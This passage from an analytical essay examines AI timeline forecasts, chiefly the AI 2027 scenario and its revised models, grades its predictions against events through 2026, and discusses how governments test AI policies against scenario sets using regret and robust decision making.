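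They maintained that, despite these errors, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model had later medians, 2029 for the first method and 2030 for the second, but still gave a 25% to 40% chance by the end of 2027. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but was certain that doublings do not get easier would still put the chance above 10%, which few governments would ignore.

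They also defended the disputed curve, arguing that someone who can reliably carry out a 100-year project has probably learned most of what a 1,000-year project requires, whereas a 10-day task may need skills that a one-day task does not. They admitted that their formula was fairly arbitrary, but found titotal's alternative less plausible.

More broadly, the team argued that forecasters can't avoid guessing when data are missing. No trend shows how much AI will speed up AI research, but a forecaster who leaves the effect out is in practice assuming it is zero, which is also a guess and probably a worse one. Everyone with a view about when AGI will arrive relies on such guesses, and by writing theirs down, the team let other people find the mistakes, as titotal had just done. They called the model the "least bad" available and challenged critics to build a better one.

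This is a good argument for publishing a rough model, but it is less useful for judging how far to trust one. Lifland acknowledged that he had probably tuned the inputs to his existing beliefs to some extent, and that having so many free choices was a reason to distrust the forecast. One commenter replied that if a curve is very sensitive to inputs the forecaster picks by intuition, the forecaster might as well draw it by hand. Another saw the model as a check that the story did not contradict existing trends, but the six curves suggest that almost any story could pass that check.

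Lifland and Kokotajlo largely did not answer the objections to the research speed-up, which was the part with the bug. They said that they had not had time to examine these objections closely and that the size of the speed-up seemed intuitively reasonable to them.

### Whether a flawed model is better than none

The model's popularity bothered titotal as much as its errors, because people were basing serious life decisions on it. Physicists expect a model to have a strong theoretical basis or to match existing data before anyone relies on it, and titotal thought this one did neither. Titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty about AI.

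Defenders answered that such plans may not exist. Someone who expects AGI within three years might take a government job now, while someone who expects it in thirty might spend a decade building expertise. No career serves both cases well. People who ignore the forecast are also acting on a model, usually an unstated one in which little changes. If preparing too early costs a few years of savings and preparing too late could be disastrous, even a weak forecast of early arrival may justify some preparation. Zvi similarly argued that people have to decide anyway, and that a stated probability and the reasons for it can help them decide better.

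The argument that acting too late does more harm than acting too early works about as well with a 5% chance as with a 40% chance, so it gives little reason to prefer this model to a rough guess. The model becomes important when a decision depends on the date. A government that needs one to two years to prepare equipment for monitoring data centres would act differently on a median of 2027 than on a median of 2032, and the second method produced both. Acting too early does harm in policy too, because officials who raise an alarm too soon may be ignored the next time.

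The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as support for his view that warnings about AI catastrophe need formal models and traditional peer review. Zvi replied that titotal's critique *was* peer review, and better than a journal would have provided. The critique was thorough, but titotal had planned to ignore the forecast and read the code only because millions of people had encountered the story. A model that a ministry uses quietly would not attract such a reader, which is a practical reason for the organised independent testing that RAND recommends.

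### A new model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced the earlier model. It keeps METR's trend but measures progress in *effective compute*, the computing power used for training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The horizon therefore no longer grows simply because time passes, and progress slows if companies run short of chips or researchers.

The new model has three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding. In the second, it develops *research taste*, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

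With Lifland's median inputs, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, almost five years later than the old model's faster-than-exponential version:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Computing power and staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as researchers | 1 year |
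| Other estimates, mainly of how horizons grow | 1 year |

The first row includes the bug fix and the addition of diminishing returns. The old model had assumed, without its makers noticing, that software improvements never get harder to find. According to the AI Futures Project, these improvements to the model changed its forecasts more than new evidence did. A range of dates from a single model leaves out this kind of error because every run uses the same equations.

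The new model's third stage is also less explosive. In the old model, once AI had fully automated research, each doubling of its effect on the pace of research took about 0.7 times as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times as long as the first. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste is improving, so ten doublings take 26 times as long as the first. But doublings still get faster in 38% of the simulations.

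The redesign did not settle the old dispute about the shape of the curve. With Kokotajlo's inputs, switching from faster-than-exponential to exponential growth delays the model's date for the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If the exponential trend uses the shorter doubling time of recent years, the date is 2030.

### Adding other kinds of evidence

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that time horizons have "huge weaknesses" as a basis for the forecast. Nobody knows which horizon corresponds to fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other measures: the revenue of the leading AI company and *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

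They give uplift the most weight. The simplest version assumes that the extra speed, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an extra speed that doubles every 5 months, and an uplift of 20 when AI can replace a company's human coders. The extra speed therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which gives a date of roughly May 2028.

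Raising the final uplift from 20 to 32, the full model's median figure, adds less than four months. This is an improvement on horizons, where the two forecasters' levels were 80 times apart. But today's uplift is also uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as something like a lower bound, and starting there would push the date to 2030. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 in a survey, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. Such surveys are weak evidence, because developers in an earlier METR trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

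All three measures gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams, because the same people chose the inputs for all three measures, which also feed into the same model of computing power and research. The three forecasters acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs.

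The August revision also added the time it takes to train a new AI, which earlier versions had left out. Researchers who find a better algorithm usually have to train a new AI before they benefit from it, so including this delay makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. The forecasters also clarified that their dates assume nobody deliberately slows AI down. The April 2025 model had stated this assumption, but the documents for its successor implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some forecasters were assuming none. This ambiguity would have made the forecasts hard to score if the predicted AI arrived late.

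### What is still in dispute

The most persistent objection is that a time horizon depends heavily on the tasks used to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. The researcher had expected the first gap to be only about fourfold. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, so at the old model's starting rate, the choice of tasks could shift the date on which AI reaches a given horizon by about 19 months.

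METR may also be unable to continue the series, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people. Kokotajlo worries that the measurements could stop just when they would show whether horizons are growing steadily or heading for infinity.

The first result seriously at odds with the revised model came within three months of the August revision and again concerned the research speed-up. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then. The old model had exaggerated AI's early effect on research, and the new one seems to have overcorrected. So titotal was right about the equation, but that doesn't show that the story's date was too early.

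Lifland and colleagues could not work out why their model had been wrong. They kept it for the time being and, to update it quickly without rebuilding it, discarded every simulation that did not match the new estimate. In the remaining runs, the median date for an AI that can replace all human AI researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later. Both dates come from the uncorrected model and depend on a small set of runs that the forecasters had considered unlikely in August.

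## Checking a scenario against events as they happen

METR's estimate for Anthropic is also relevant to the story itself, because *AI 2027* gives dated figures for how much AI speeds up research. It also gives dated figures for revenue, benchmark scores and computing power. Many of those dates have passed, so readers can check the early part of the story without trusting any model of the later part.

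### One pace for the whole story

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compares the AI 2027 scenario's claims about 2025 with what happened. In this method, the forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast events are moving relative to the scenario and stretches or shrinks the rest of its timeline to match.

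If a company reaches a valuation after six months in the story but twelve months in reality, the pace for that prediction is 0.5. If the overall pace is p, an event that comes T months after publication in the story should come T/p months after publication in reality.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace overall. The scenario's takeoff fills 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 51 months, so the real takeoff would run from about December 2027 to mid-2029. They give the same range, but shift it to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because they expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

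These were the main results for 2025:

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising during 2025 | At the end of 2025, about where the story had started |
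| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |

The software-repair score had started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted gain. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the shortfall. OpenAI audited part of it and found that many of the tests rejected correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). The grade for computing power is also uncertain, because companies rarely disclose the size of their training runs. Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess is that no run in 2025 was much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released that February.

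Most of the descriptive predictions did well. In the story, assistants that order food or add up a spreadsheet struggle to find users in 2025, while specialised coding agents take off, and both happened. The story's leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was 0 to 2 months. Some of the correct predictions deserve little credit. For example, the story's account of how companies train models to follow a written set of rules was already true when the story was published, as Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge.

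### Weights and self-grading

The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule, and these raise the average.

Suppose the seven computing predictions each score 100%, and the other eight, spread over four categories, each score 53%. The mean over all fifteen predictions is then 75%, but the mean of the five category averages is 62%.

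Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer the average over categories because they are fairly confident about computing power and much less sure what a given amount of it can do. That is a good reason. But the choice matters a great deal once they stretch the rest of the story:

| Pace | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 58% (lowest average over categories) | April 2028 | January 2030 |
| 65% (headline figure) | December 2027 | June 2029 |
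| 75% (mean over predictions) | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% (median over predictions) | May 2027 | July 2028 |

Moving from the headline figure to the median over predictions brings superintelligence forward by almost a year, without a single new observation.

The grade for time horizons similarly depends on which curve is used for comparison. METR's measurements show progress at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives on the story's date, but only 0.66 times the pace of the team's published curve, which contained the drawing error. If the whole story moved at the first pace, the takeoff would start in December 2026. At the second, it would start in November 2027. Comparison with the model run is a fairer test of the model, but I think any public grading should put the published curve first, because that comparison is a fairer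 test of what readers saw in 2025, and nobody outside the team could have held it to a curve it had not shown them.

Lifland and Kokotajlo published all of these figures and led with one of the less flattering ones, which counts in their favour. Still, people who grade their own story decide which sentences count as predictions and how closely events must match them. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, was more favourable than their own assessment. It found that events due by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and described the story as about a month late. Covering four months of the story in five months is a pace of 80%, which would move the start of the takeoff from January to June 2027 if it continued.

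In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. They had also changed the list of predictions. Dropping the benchmark scores for mid-2025 removed one of the worst results, and dropping the computing figures for late 2025 removed several good ones, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise came from faster progress.

*AI 2027* was most wrong about public attention, which grew much less than in the story, at least on the survey question the team had chosen. A team member suggested under the August update that they should perhaps have left this category out, because AI does not advance faster when the public notices it. Leaving it out makes sense for estimating dates, and would have made the estimates earlier. But a ministry that uses the scenario to think about political pressure needs the grade for public attention as much as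 any other.

The August review also found errors that a single measure of pace would hide. The section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", was fairly accurate. In the mid-2026 section, China merges its AI projects and puts great effort into acquiring computing power, but Lifland and colleagues saw no sign of that. They also doubted that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the level of security that the leading company has in the story. If AI advances on schedule while government action and security improvements come later than predicted, stretching the whole timeline by one factor will put events in the wrong order.

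### The marks for 2026

The AI Futures Project also listed what the story depicts for 2026 before the year's results were known. The leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion, and AI makes software research 1.9 times faster by the end of the year.

Whether OpenAI reached the scenario's revenue mark depends on the accounting method, which the scenario does not specify. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, just short of the mark, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). A figure of $70 billion had circulated in September, but Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) that it counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. By that method, OpenAI passed the mark months early.

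Valuation is close too, but it moves so quickly that a grader's verdict could change from one week to the next. Anthropic went public on 19 November and ended its first day worth roughly $1.75 trillion, with its shares 17% above the offer price, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The shares fell below the offer price within a week, leaving the company worth less than $1.5 trillion. By 4 December they were about 45% above the offer price, and Anthropic was worth about $2.2 trillion.

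The research speed-up matters most, because the rest of the story depends on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence so far, and Lifland and colleagues derived their factor of 1.7 from it. That factor describes all progress in AI capability, whereas the story's 1.9 describes software research alone. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the two differ because capability comes from computing power as well as better software. If AI speeds up only the software, software progress has to speed up by a larger factor than overall progress.

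Suppose computing power and software each used to provide half of all progress. Progress is now 1.7 times the old total, and computing power still supplies 0.5 times the old total, so software supplies the remaining 1.2. This is 2.4 times software's old contribution, well above the scenario's figure.

Researchers' work must have sped up even more than software progress, since they also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in software. Cotra also allows for good ideas becoming harder to find, and estimates that if AI has doubled overall progress, labour today is sped up by a factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. So "AI speeds up research" could mean a factor of 1.7, 2.4 or 10 at the same company in the same month, and only 2.4 is comparable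 with the story's figure.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that a factor of 1.7 for overall progress puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also considers the result several months ahead of the story. Both rely on METR, whose work outsiders cannot fully check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

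In February the same measure was roughly eight months behind the scenario. It gained about thirteen months in less than a year, so either research accelerated sharply or the February estimate was too low. If research accelerated, it was wrong to extend the scenario at a constant pace, because progress driven by a feedback loop can run behind schedule for a year and then get ahead of it.

The time horizon needed to match the scenario is even less settled than the revenue needed. In a typical run of the April 2025 model at the scenario's pace, the time horizon reaches about three working weeks, at 80% success, by the end of 2026. Under the newer model, it must reach about a year of work by then. METR's spring figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes was more than five doublings short of three working weeks. The speed-up and the time horizon therefore give opposite indications of progress against the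 scenario, and averaging them would hide the disagreement.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The team has revised its own forecasts as the evidence came in. The rows below use different milestones, so the dates are only roughly comparable:

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Later in 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| Start of 2026 | AI replaces a company's human coders | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
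| April 2026 | AI replaces a company's human coders | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | AI replaces human AI researchers | 2027 | 2027 |

The first two rows come from a footnote in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk essay that three of the story's authors wrote with some of their critics. They attribute the shift to later dates partly to events and partly to improvements in their model.

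The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the move back. New models had kept up the fast trend in time horizons, and METR had revised its measurements. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thinks an AI needs to replace human coders, from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The shorter doubling times follow from measurements, but the lower threshold is a new judgement that no measurement required.

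The August update changed little. After METR's assessment, the whole team moved their forecasts to 2027 and gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Kokotajlo pushed his median date for AGI back by two years within months of publishing the scenario, and has since moved his other dates earlier. Such reversals don't imply bad forecasting, because a forecaster who could predict the direction of the next revision should already have made it. But a government that rewrote its plans after each update would have slowed down and then rushed. Anyone who cites one of these dates should also give the month in which the team published it.

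### What an early hit proves

A scenario can match events for a year and still be unlikely. Suppose a planner gives a fast scenario a 20% chance and a slower rival 80%. An event occurs that had a 90% chance under the fast scenario and a 60% chance under the rival. The probability of the fast scenario becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66,

or about 27%. The scenario passed its test, and the planner should still bet against it.

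Three such events would raise the probability to 46% if they were independent, but early hits in AI rarely are. One strong new model can raise benchmark scores, revenue and valuations together, and three hits with a single cause provide little more evidence than one. In this example, a miss would have been more informative than a hit, lowering the probability from 20% to about 6%.

The story's first year gave critics and supporters little to argue about. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will spread gradually, like electricity or the internet. According to Asterisk, members of the two camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop in July 2025 and found none. Both camps expect AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, so a record score does almost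 nothing to settle their disagreement. Both would also be unsurprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight in 2029.

Scenarios that share their opening years raise the same problem. The two endings of *AI 2027* are identical until they divide, so no correct prediction before then favours either of them. Several scenarios in *Possible Futures* also start similarly. The compute curves for Diplomacy and Arms Race both grow by a factor of 3.25 in the first year. On the steep reading of the slowdown, the largest training run in Arms Race is 9% bigger than in Diplomacy in 2027 and 19% bigger in 2028. Outsiders might notice the 55% difference in 2030, but the decisions that separate the two futures would be long past by then.

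### Choosing signposts

The same arithmetic shows which events are worth watching. The table starts from the same 20% belief in the fast scenario:

| Chance under fast scenario | Chance under rival | Chance that it happens | Belief if it happens | Belief if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| 90% | 60% | 66% | 27% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 14% | 71% | 12% |
| 10% | 1% | 3% | 71% | 19% |

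The first event is useless as a signpost, however dramatic it looks on the news. The third is the most useful. The fourth would be just as convincing if it happened, but it almost certainly won't, and its absence says very little. A good signpost is much likelier under one scenario than under the others, and has a fair chance of occurring while there is still time to act. (What a government should do when it occurs is a separate question.)

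Faster AI research is the best candidate for a test between *AI 2027* and its rival. In the joint essay, both camps agree that until AI can match top humans at almost everything, automating one part of research will expose bottlenecks elsewhere, and progress will accelerate, "but not dramatically so". Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. METR's estimate of the current pace is about at that threshold. This is some evidence against the view that bottlenecks would prevent dramatic acceleration, but the estimate is too uncertain to settle the matter.

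Sarma and colleagues look for evidence that could settle each of the main disputes about AI. To learn whether today's methods can reach AGI, they would check whether models from training runs costing $10 billion or more handle new kinds of problems as well as familiar ones. For takeoff, they would track how much AI research is done by AI. They name two observations that would cast doubt on slower scenarios: AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own, and AI doing most of the work in over half of AI research.

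Researchers found no good signpost for how fast AI will change the economy. Companies have adopted AI unusually quickly, yet economic statistics have shown little effect. Someone who expects slow change can point to the statistics, while someone who expects fast change can answer that electricity also took decades to show up in them. More data will not settle the disagreement if both sides can explain every result in advance.

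The people who need a signpost must also be able to see it. The best data on automated research, such as records of code changes and internal measures of productivity, belong to the AI companies. Sarma and colleagues suggest sharing the data with regulators or an independent body. METR's access to Anthropic is a version of this, but because of the redactions, officials can read the conclusion without being able to check much of the reasoning.

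Finally, the definition has to be precise enough to score. Anthropic had predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027 but said little about what would happen before then. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the phrase precisely enough that the prediction could turn out false, then works out what would have to happen earlier for it to be likely. A scenario team can do the same with each of its endings, and it should fix details such as the accounting method for revenue before anyone knows the result.

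### When publishing a scenario changes the outcome

Unlike a weather forecast, a scenario can affect what it describes. Moore's law, for example, helped to fulfil itself. Sarma and colleagues report that the American semiconductor industry made it the baseline for its technology roadmap in 1994, and that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep up. The law stayed accurate for so long partly because companies worked to meet it.

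A warning is meant to make its own prediction less likely to come true. Kokotajlo and colleagues hoped that *AI 2027* would start a conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures", and if that steering works, the forecast will turn out to be wrong. The tension is sharper in the November 2026 update, which calls for an industry-wide pause to prevent what it forecasts.

Readers may not react to a scenario as its writers hope. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed AI up. An official who reads about a close race between the United States and China might conclude that both should slow down, or that America should spend more to win. The second reaction would help bring about the race in the scenario, and a grader would then credit the scenario with predicting a race it had partly caused.

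It is hard to establish whether *AI 2027* has had either effect. The Asterisk essay reports that it was "read much more widely" than its authors expected. That is evidence of reach, but showing influence would require a decision that an official or executive made differently because of the story, and nobody seems to have documented one. The companies' behaviour is especially hard to attribute to the story because, before it appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. A company that automates its research in 2027 may therefore be carrying out its own plan.

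Suppose, however, that governments did heed the warning, that the United States and China agreed in early 2027 to stop larger training runs, and that nobody has built superintelligence by the end of 2028. Under the updating rule, it would be a mistake to count this as a plain miss, because an effective agreement would make superintelligence very unlikely whether or not the story was right about how fast AI would advance. The chance of seeing no superintelligence might be 98% if the story was right and 99% if it was wrong, so a 20% belief in the story would stay at about 20%. Without an agreement, those chances might be 40% and 95%, and the same observation would cut the belief to about 10%.

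Any forecaster whose prediction fails could also use this reasoning as an excuse. To limit that, the forecaster has to state the condition before the event, and graders have to check that somebody acted on the warning and that the action was large enough to matter. Predictions that fell due before the agreement still count in full. Later predictions that depended on unrestricted training are void and don't count as right or wrong.

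Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but they have not said how long a slowdown must last to count as substantial. If a leading company paused for two months in 2027 and AI replaced its researchers in February 2028, critics could say the forecast was wrong, while the forecasters could say it no longer applied. They could prevent this dispute by publishing a minimum length in months now.

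## Testing policies against a set of scenarios

An official drafting an AI law this year can't wait for forecasters to agree on what counts as a substantial slowdown. She may not need them to agree if the law would work tolerably well whether AI takes over AI research in 2027, in 2040 or never. Many planners therefore consider a set of scenarios valid if its users choose better policies than they would have without it, even if none of the scenarios comes true.

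### Robust decision making

The best-developed version of this view grew out of arguments at RAND in the early 1980s. In 1982 Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, and a British fleet sailed to retake them. Some RAND analysts distrusted the computer simulations of combat their colleagues were building and challenged them to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces were involved, and there was time to run the models. The modellers declined, saying that their simulations provided insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

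Robert Lempert and others at RAND later worked out an answer. A model too crude to predict the war might still have shown the British which mixes of ships would do badly under many different assumptions about, say, Argentine missiles. Their method, *robust decision making*, is meant for situations in which people cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how the system works. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. The method has five steps:

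1. The people involved agree on their goals, the policies to compare and the main things they don't know.
2. Analysts run each policy through a model in hundreds or thousands of different futures.
3. They look for the conditions under which each policy fails.
4. They revise the policies, often by adding triggers, which are observable events that would lead the government to change course.
5. They test the revised policies again and search for futures in which these fail too.

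The third step usually relies on scenario discovery. Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, define the resulting scenarios as sets of futures in which a proposed policy misses its goals. Each scenario describes a weakness in the policy, so nobody has to believe that the scenario will happen.

Lempert and David Robalino applied an early version of the method to climate policy in 2000. They compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together and neither. Their model had thirty uncertain inputs, such as how quickly businesses learn about new technology from one another. They assembled 1,611 combinations of inputs that reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000. The emissions these combinations projected for around 2050 still differed by up to a factor of ten, so matching fifty years of history did little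 to narrow the range of projections.

Both the tax and the subsidy came with rules for changing them. The government would return the tax to its starting level in a recession. It would end the subsidy once the technology had reached a set share of the market, or had failed to reach a minimum share in time. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and businesses adopted clean technology readily, but only slightly better than the tax and subsidy combined. Otherwise the combination did best. A government could therefore choose the combination without knowing how bad climate change would be. Robalino and Lempert then ran a computer search of the inputs they had not yet examined and found no future that contradicted this conclusion.

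AI planners lack a trusted model of this kind. They usually ask people to judge how each policy would fare in a handful of written scenarios, which makes the choice of scenarios much more important.

### A worked example of regret

Planners often compare policies by *regret*, which is how much more a policy loses in a given future than the best available policy would have lost there. Suppose a government has two options. Under policy A it makes light rules and waits. Under policy B it pays now for safety testing, monitoring and emergency plans. These are invented losses in billions of euros:

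| | Stagnation | Steady progress | Takeoff | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under A | 10 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Loss under B | 30 | 35 | 50 | 50 |
| Regret under A | 0 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Regret under B | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

A government that wants to keep its largest possible regret small will choose B, whose largest regret is 20, compared with 40 for A. But suppose it gives stagnation a 60% chance and the other two futures 20% each. The expected loss is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.2 × 90 = 32 under A and 35 under B, so A is better on average.

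The two rules give different results because the first does not account for how likely takeoff is. If stagnation stays three times as likely as steady progress, B has the lower expected loss once takeoff is more than about 26% likely.

If takeoff is removed from the set, the largest regret under A falls to 5, while under B it is still 20, so A wins on regret as well, even though the policies and their losses have not changed. Adding a scenario can have the same effect, so the people who choose the scenarios can determine which policy wins. If the set included a future in which a government abuses its emergency powers, with a loss of 10 under A and 70 under B, the largest regret under B would be 60 and A would win again.

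The government may gain more by revising its options than by choosing between A and B. Under policy C, it starts with A and switches to testing and monitoring when it sees early signs of a takeoff. Suppose C loses 12, 38 and 60 in the three original futures. Its largest regret is 10 and its expected loss is about 27, so it beats A and B on both measures. If the signs come late and C loses 85 in a takeoff, its largest regret rises to 35, well above B's, and its expected loss is almost the same as A's.

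### AI scenarios in government

The British government has changed its mind about which futures to include in its AI scenarios. When the Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023, it defined five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gave 32 combinations. It removed the implausible and incoherent ones, and experts voted for five of the remaining 13. In its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, published in 2025, the Office says it "deliberately avoided including any scenarios that are largely benign or favourable". Most of the experts it spoke to thought that governments would have to act to secure the benefits of AI and control the risks.

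That belief is reasonable, but it biases the test, because an expensive precaution will look better if the set contains no future in which it turns out to be unnecessary. In the 2026 update, the Government Office for Science wanted a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, so it added *Augmented Growth*, a scenario in which the economy booms, many new jobs appear and international standards keep AI mostly secure.

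The new set still has a gap, which the Office acknowledges, because its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will also be more widely used. Very capable AI might instead spread slowly because of its cost, the law or public distrust. A department planning a huge retraining programme should want to know how the programme would fare in that future, but it will have to write the scenario itself.

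The Office reports that departments across government have used the first set of scenarios to stress-test policies. This shows demand for them, but a department can test a policy without changing it.

Canada's exercise concentrated on security. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios*, describe five scenarios for 2030, which the organisers selected to bring out neglected risks:

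| Scenario | Main risk | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Misuse of AI at about today's level | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious Precipice | Humans gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | War between rivals with superintelligence | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
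| Hyperpower | Global tyranny by whoever controls the only superintelligence | Cooperate to ensure that it serves humanity |
| Rogue ASI | Uncontrollable superintelligence threatens humanity's existence | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Matching a response to each scenario helps officials see what they would need to do in each future. But they have to act before they know which future is coming, so they also need to know how each response would work in the other scenarios. For example, promoting AI adoption makes sense in AI Stall but could make things worse in Precarious Precipice, where people hand over too many decisions to AI. The workshop's recommendations partly address this conflict by combining support for reliable, controllable AI with limits on its use in areas such as nuclear missile launch.

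The workshop's main recommendation was that governments start preparing for the possibility of AGI or superintelligence within five years. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the findings preliminary and hope they will lead to more detailed planning. The workshop's known result is therefore a list of proposals. Both men also reviewed *Possible Futures* for the Centre for Future Generations, so similar conclusions from the two projects would be only weak confirmation of each other.

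### Forty policies, five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations has gone further in testing the same policies against every scenario. When it published *Possible Futures*, it drew general lessons for policymakers, such as that technical safeguards will come under growing pressure and that AI may concentrate power in the companies that control chips and data centres. It also concluded that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely", although it declined to give likelihoods for the scenarios themselves. Someone who disagrees with that conclusion cannot use the set to test a policy against a non-disruptive future, because it contains none.

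The Centre for Future Generations followed up in April 2026 with *AI Preparedness*, which started from more than forty policy options for Europe. Evaluators rated each option for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five scenarios. They also said how confident they were in recommending it, and picked their ten favourites. The Centre kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, and flagged an option as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw serious downsides in particular scenarios.

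One of the twenty policies is a single European capital market, which would help AI companies raise money. The Centre calls it critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Take-off, important in Diplomacy, and valuable but less urgent in Plateau. These ratings show where the policy helps most, but they don't describe a future in which it fails. Step 3 of robust decision making would require the evaluators to look for one. For instance, a single market might expose savers across Europe to losses from the investment collapse in Plateau.

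The Centre also warns readers not to pick individual options from the list, because many of them depend on each other. For example, the proposed European research centre for AI needs computing power from the special zones that another option would create. If the options do depend on each other, the evaluators should have tested the whole package, including versions in which governments adopt only half of it. Partial adoption is likely, since the Centre rates the proposed capital market very urgent, very difficult and politically hard to achieve. The Centre also prefers options that work in every scenario to those that matter in only one. This could easily exclude an emergency power to halt dangerous training runs, which might be nearly useless in four scenarios but indispensable in the fifth.

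The Centre for Future Generations has told funders that *Possible Futures* influenced thinking among officials at the OECD, the European Commission and national governments. In its final report on a $30,000 grant, the Centre describes briefings and interactive sessions with officials, whose questions led it to update the scenarios. The officials may well have changed their own views too, but the evidence for that comes from the organisation that was seeking money for the work.

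### Playing the future

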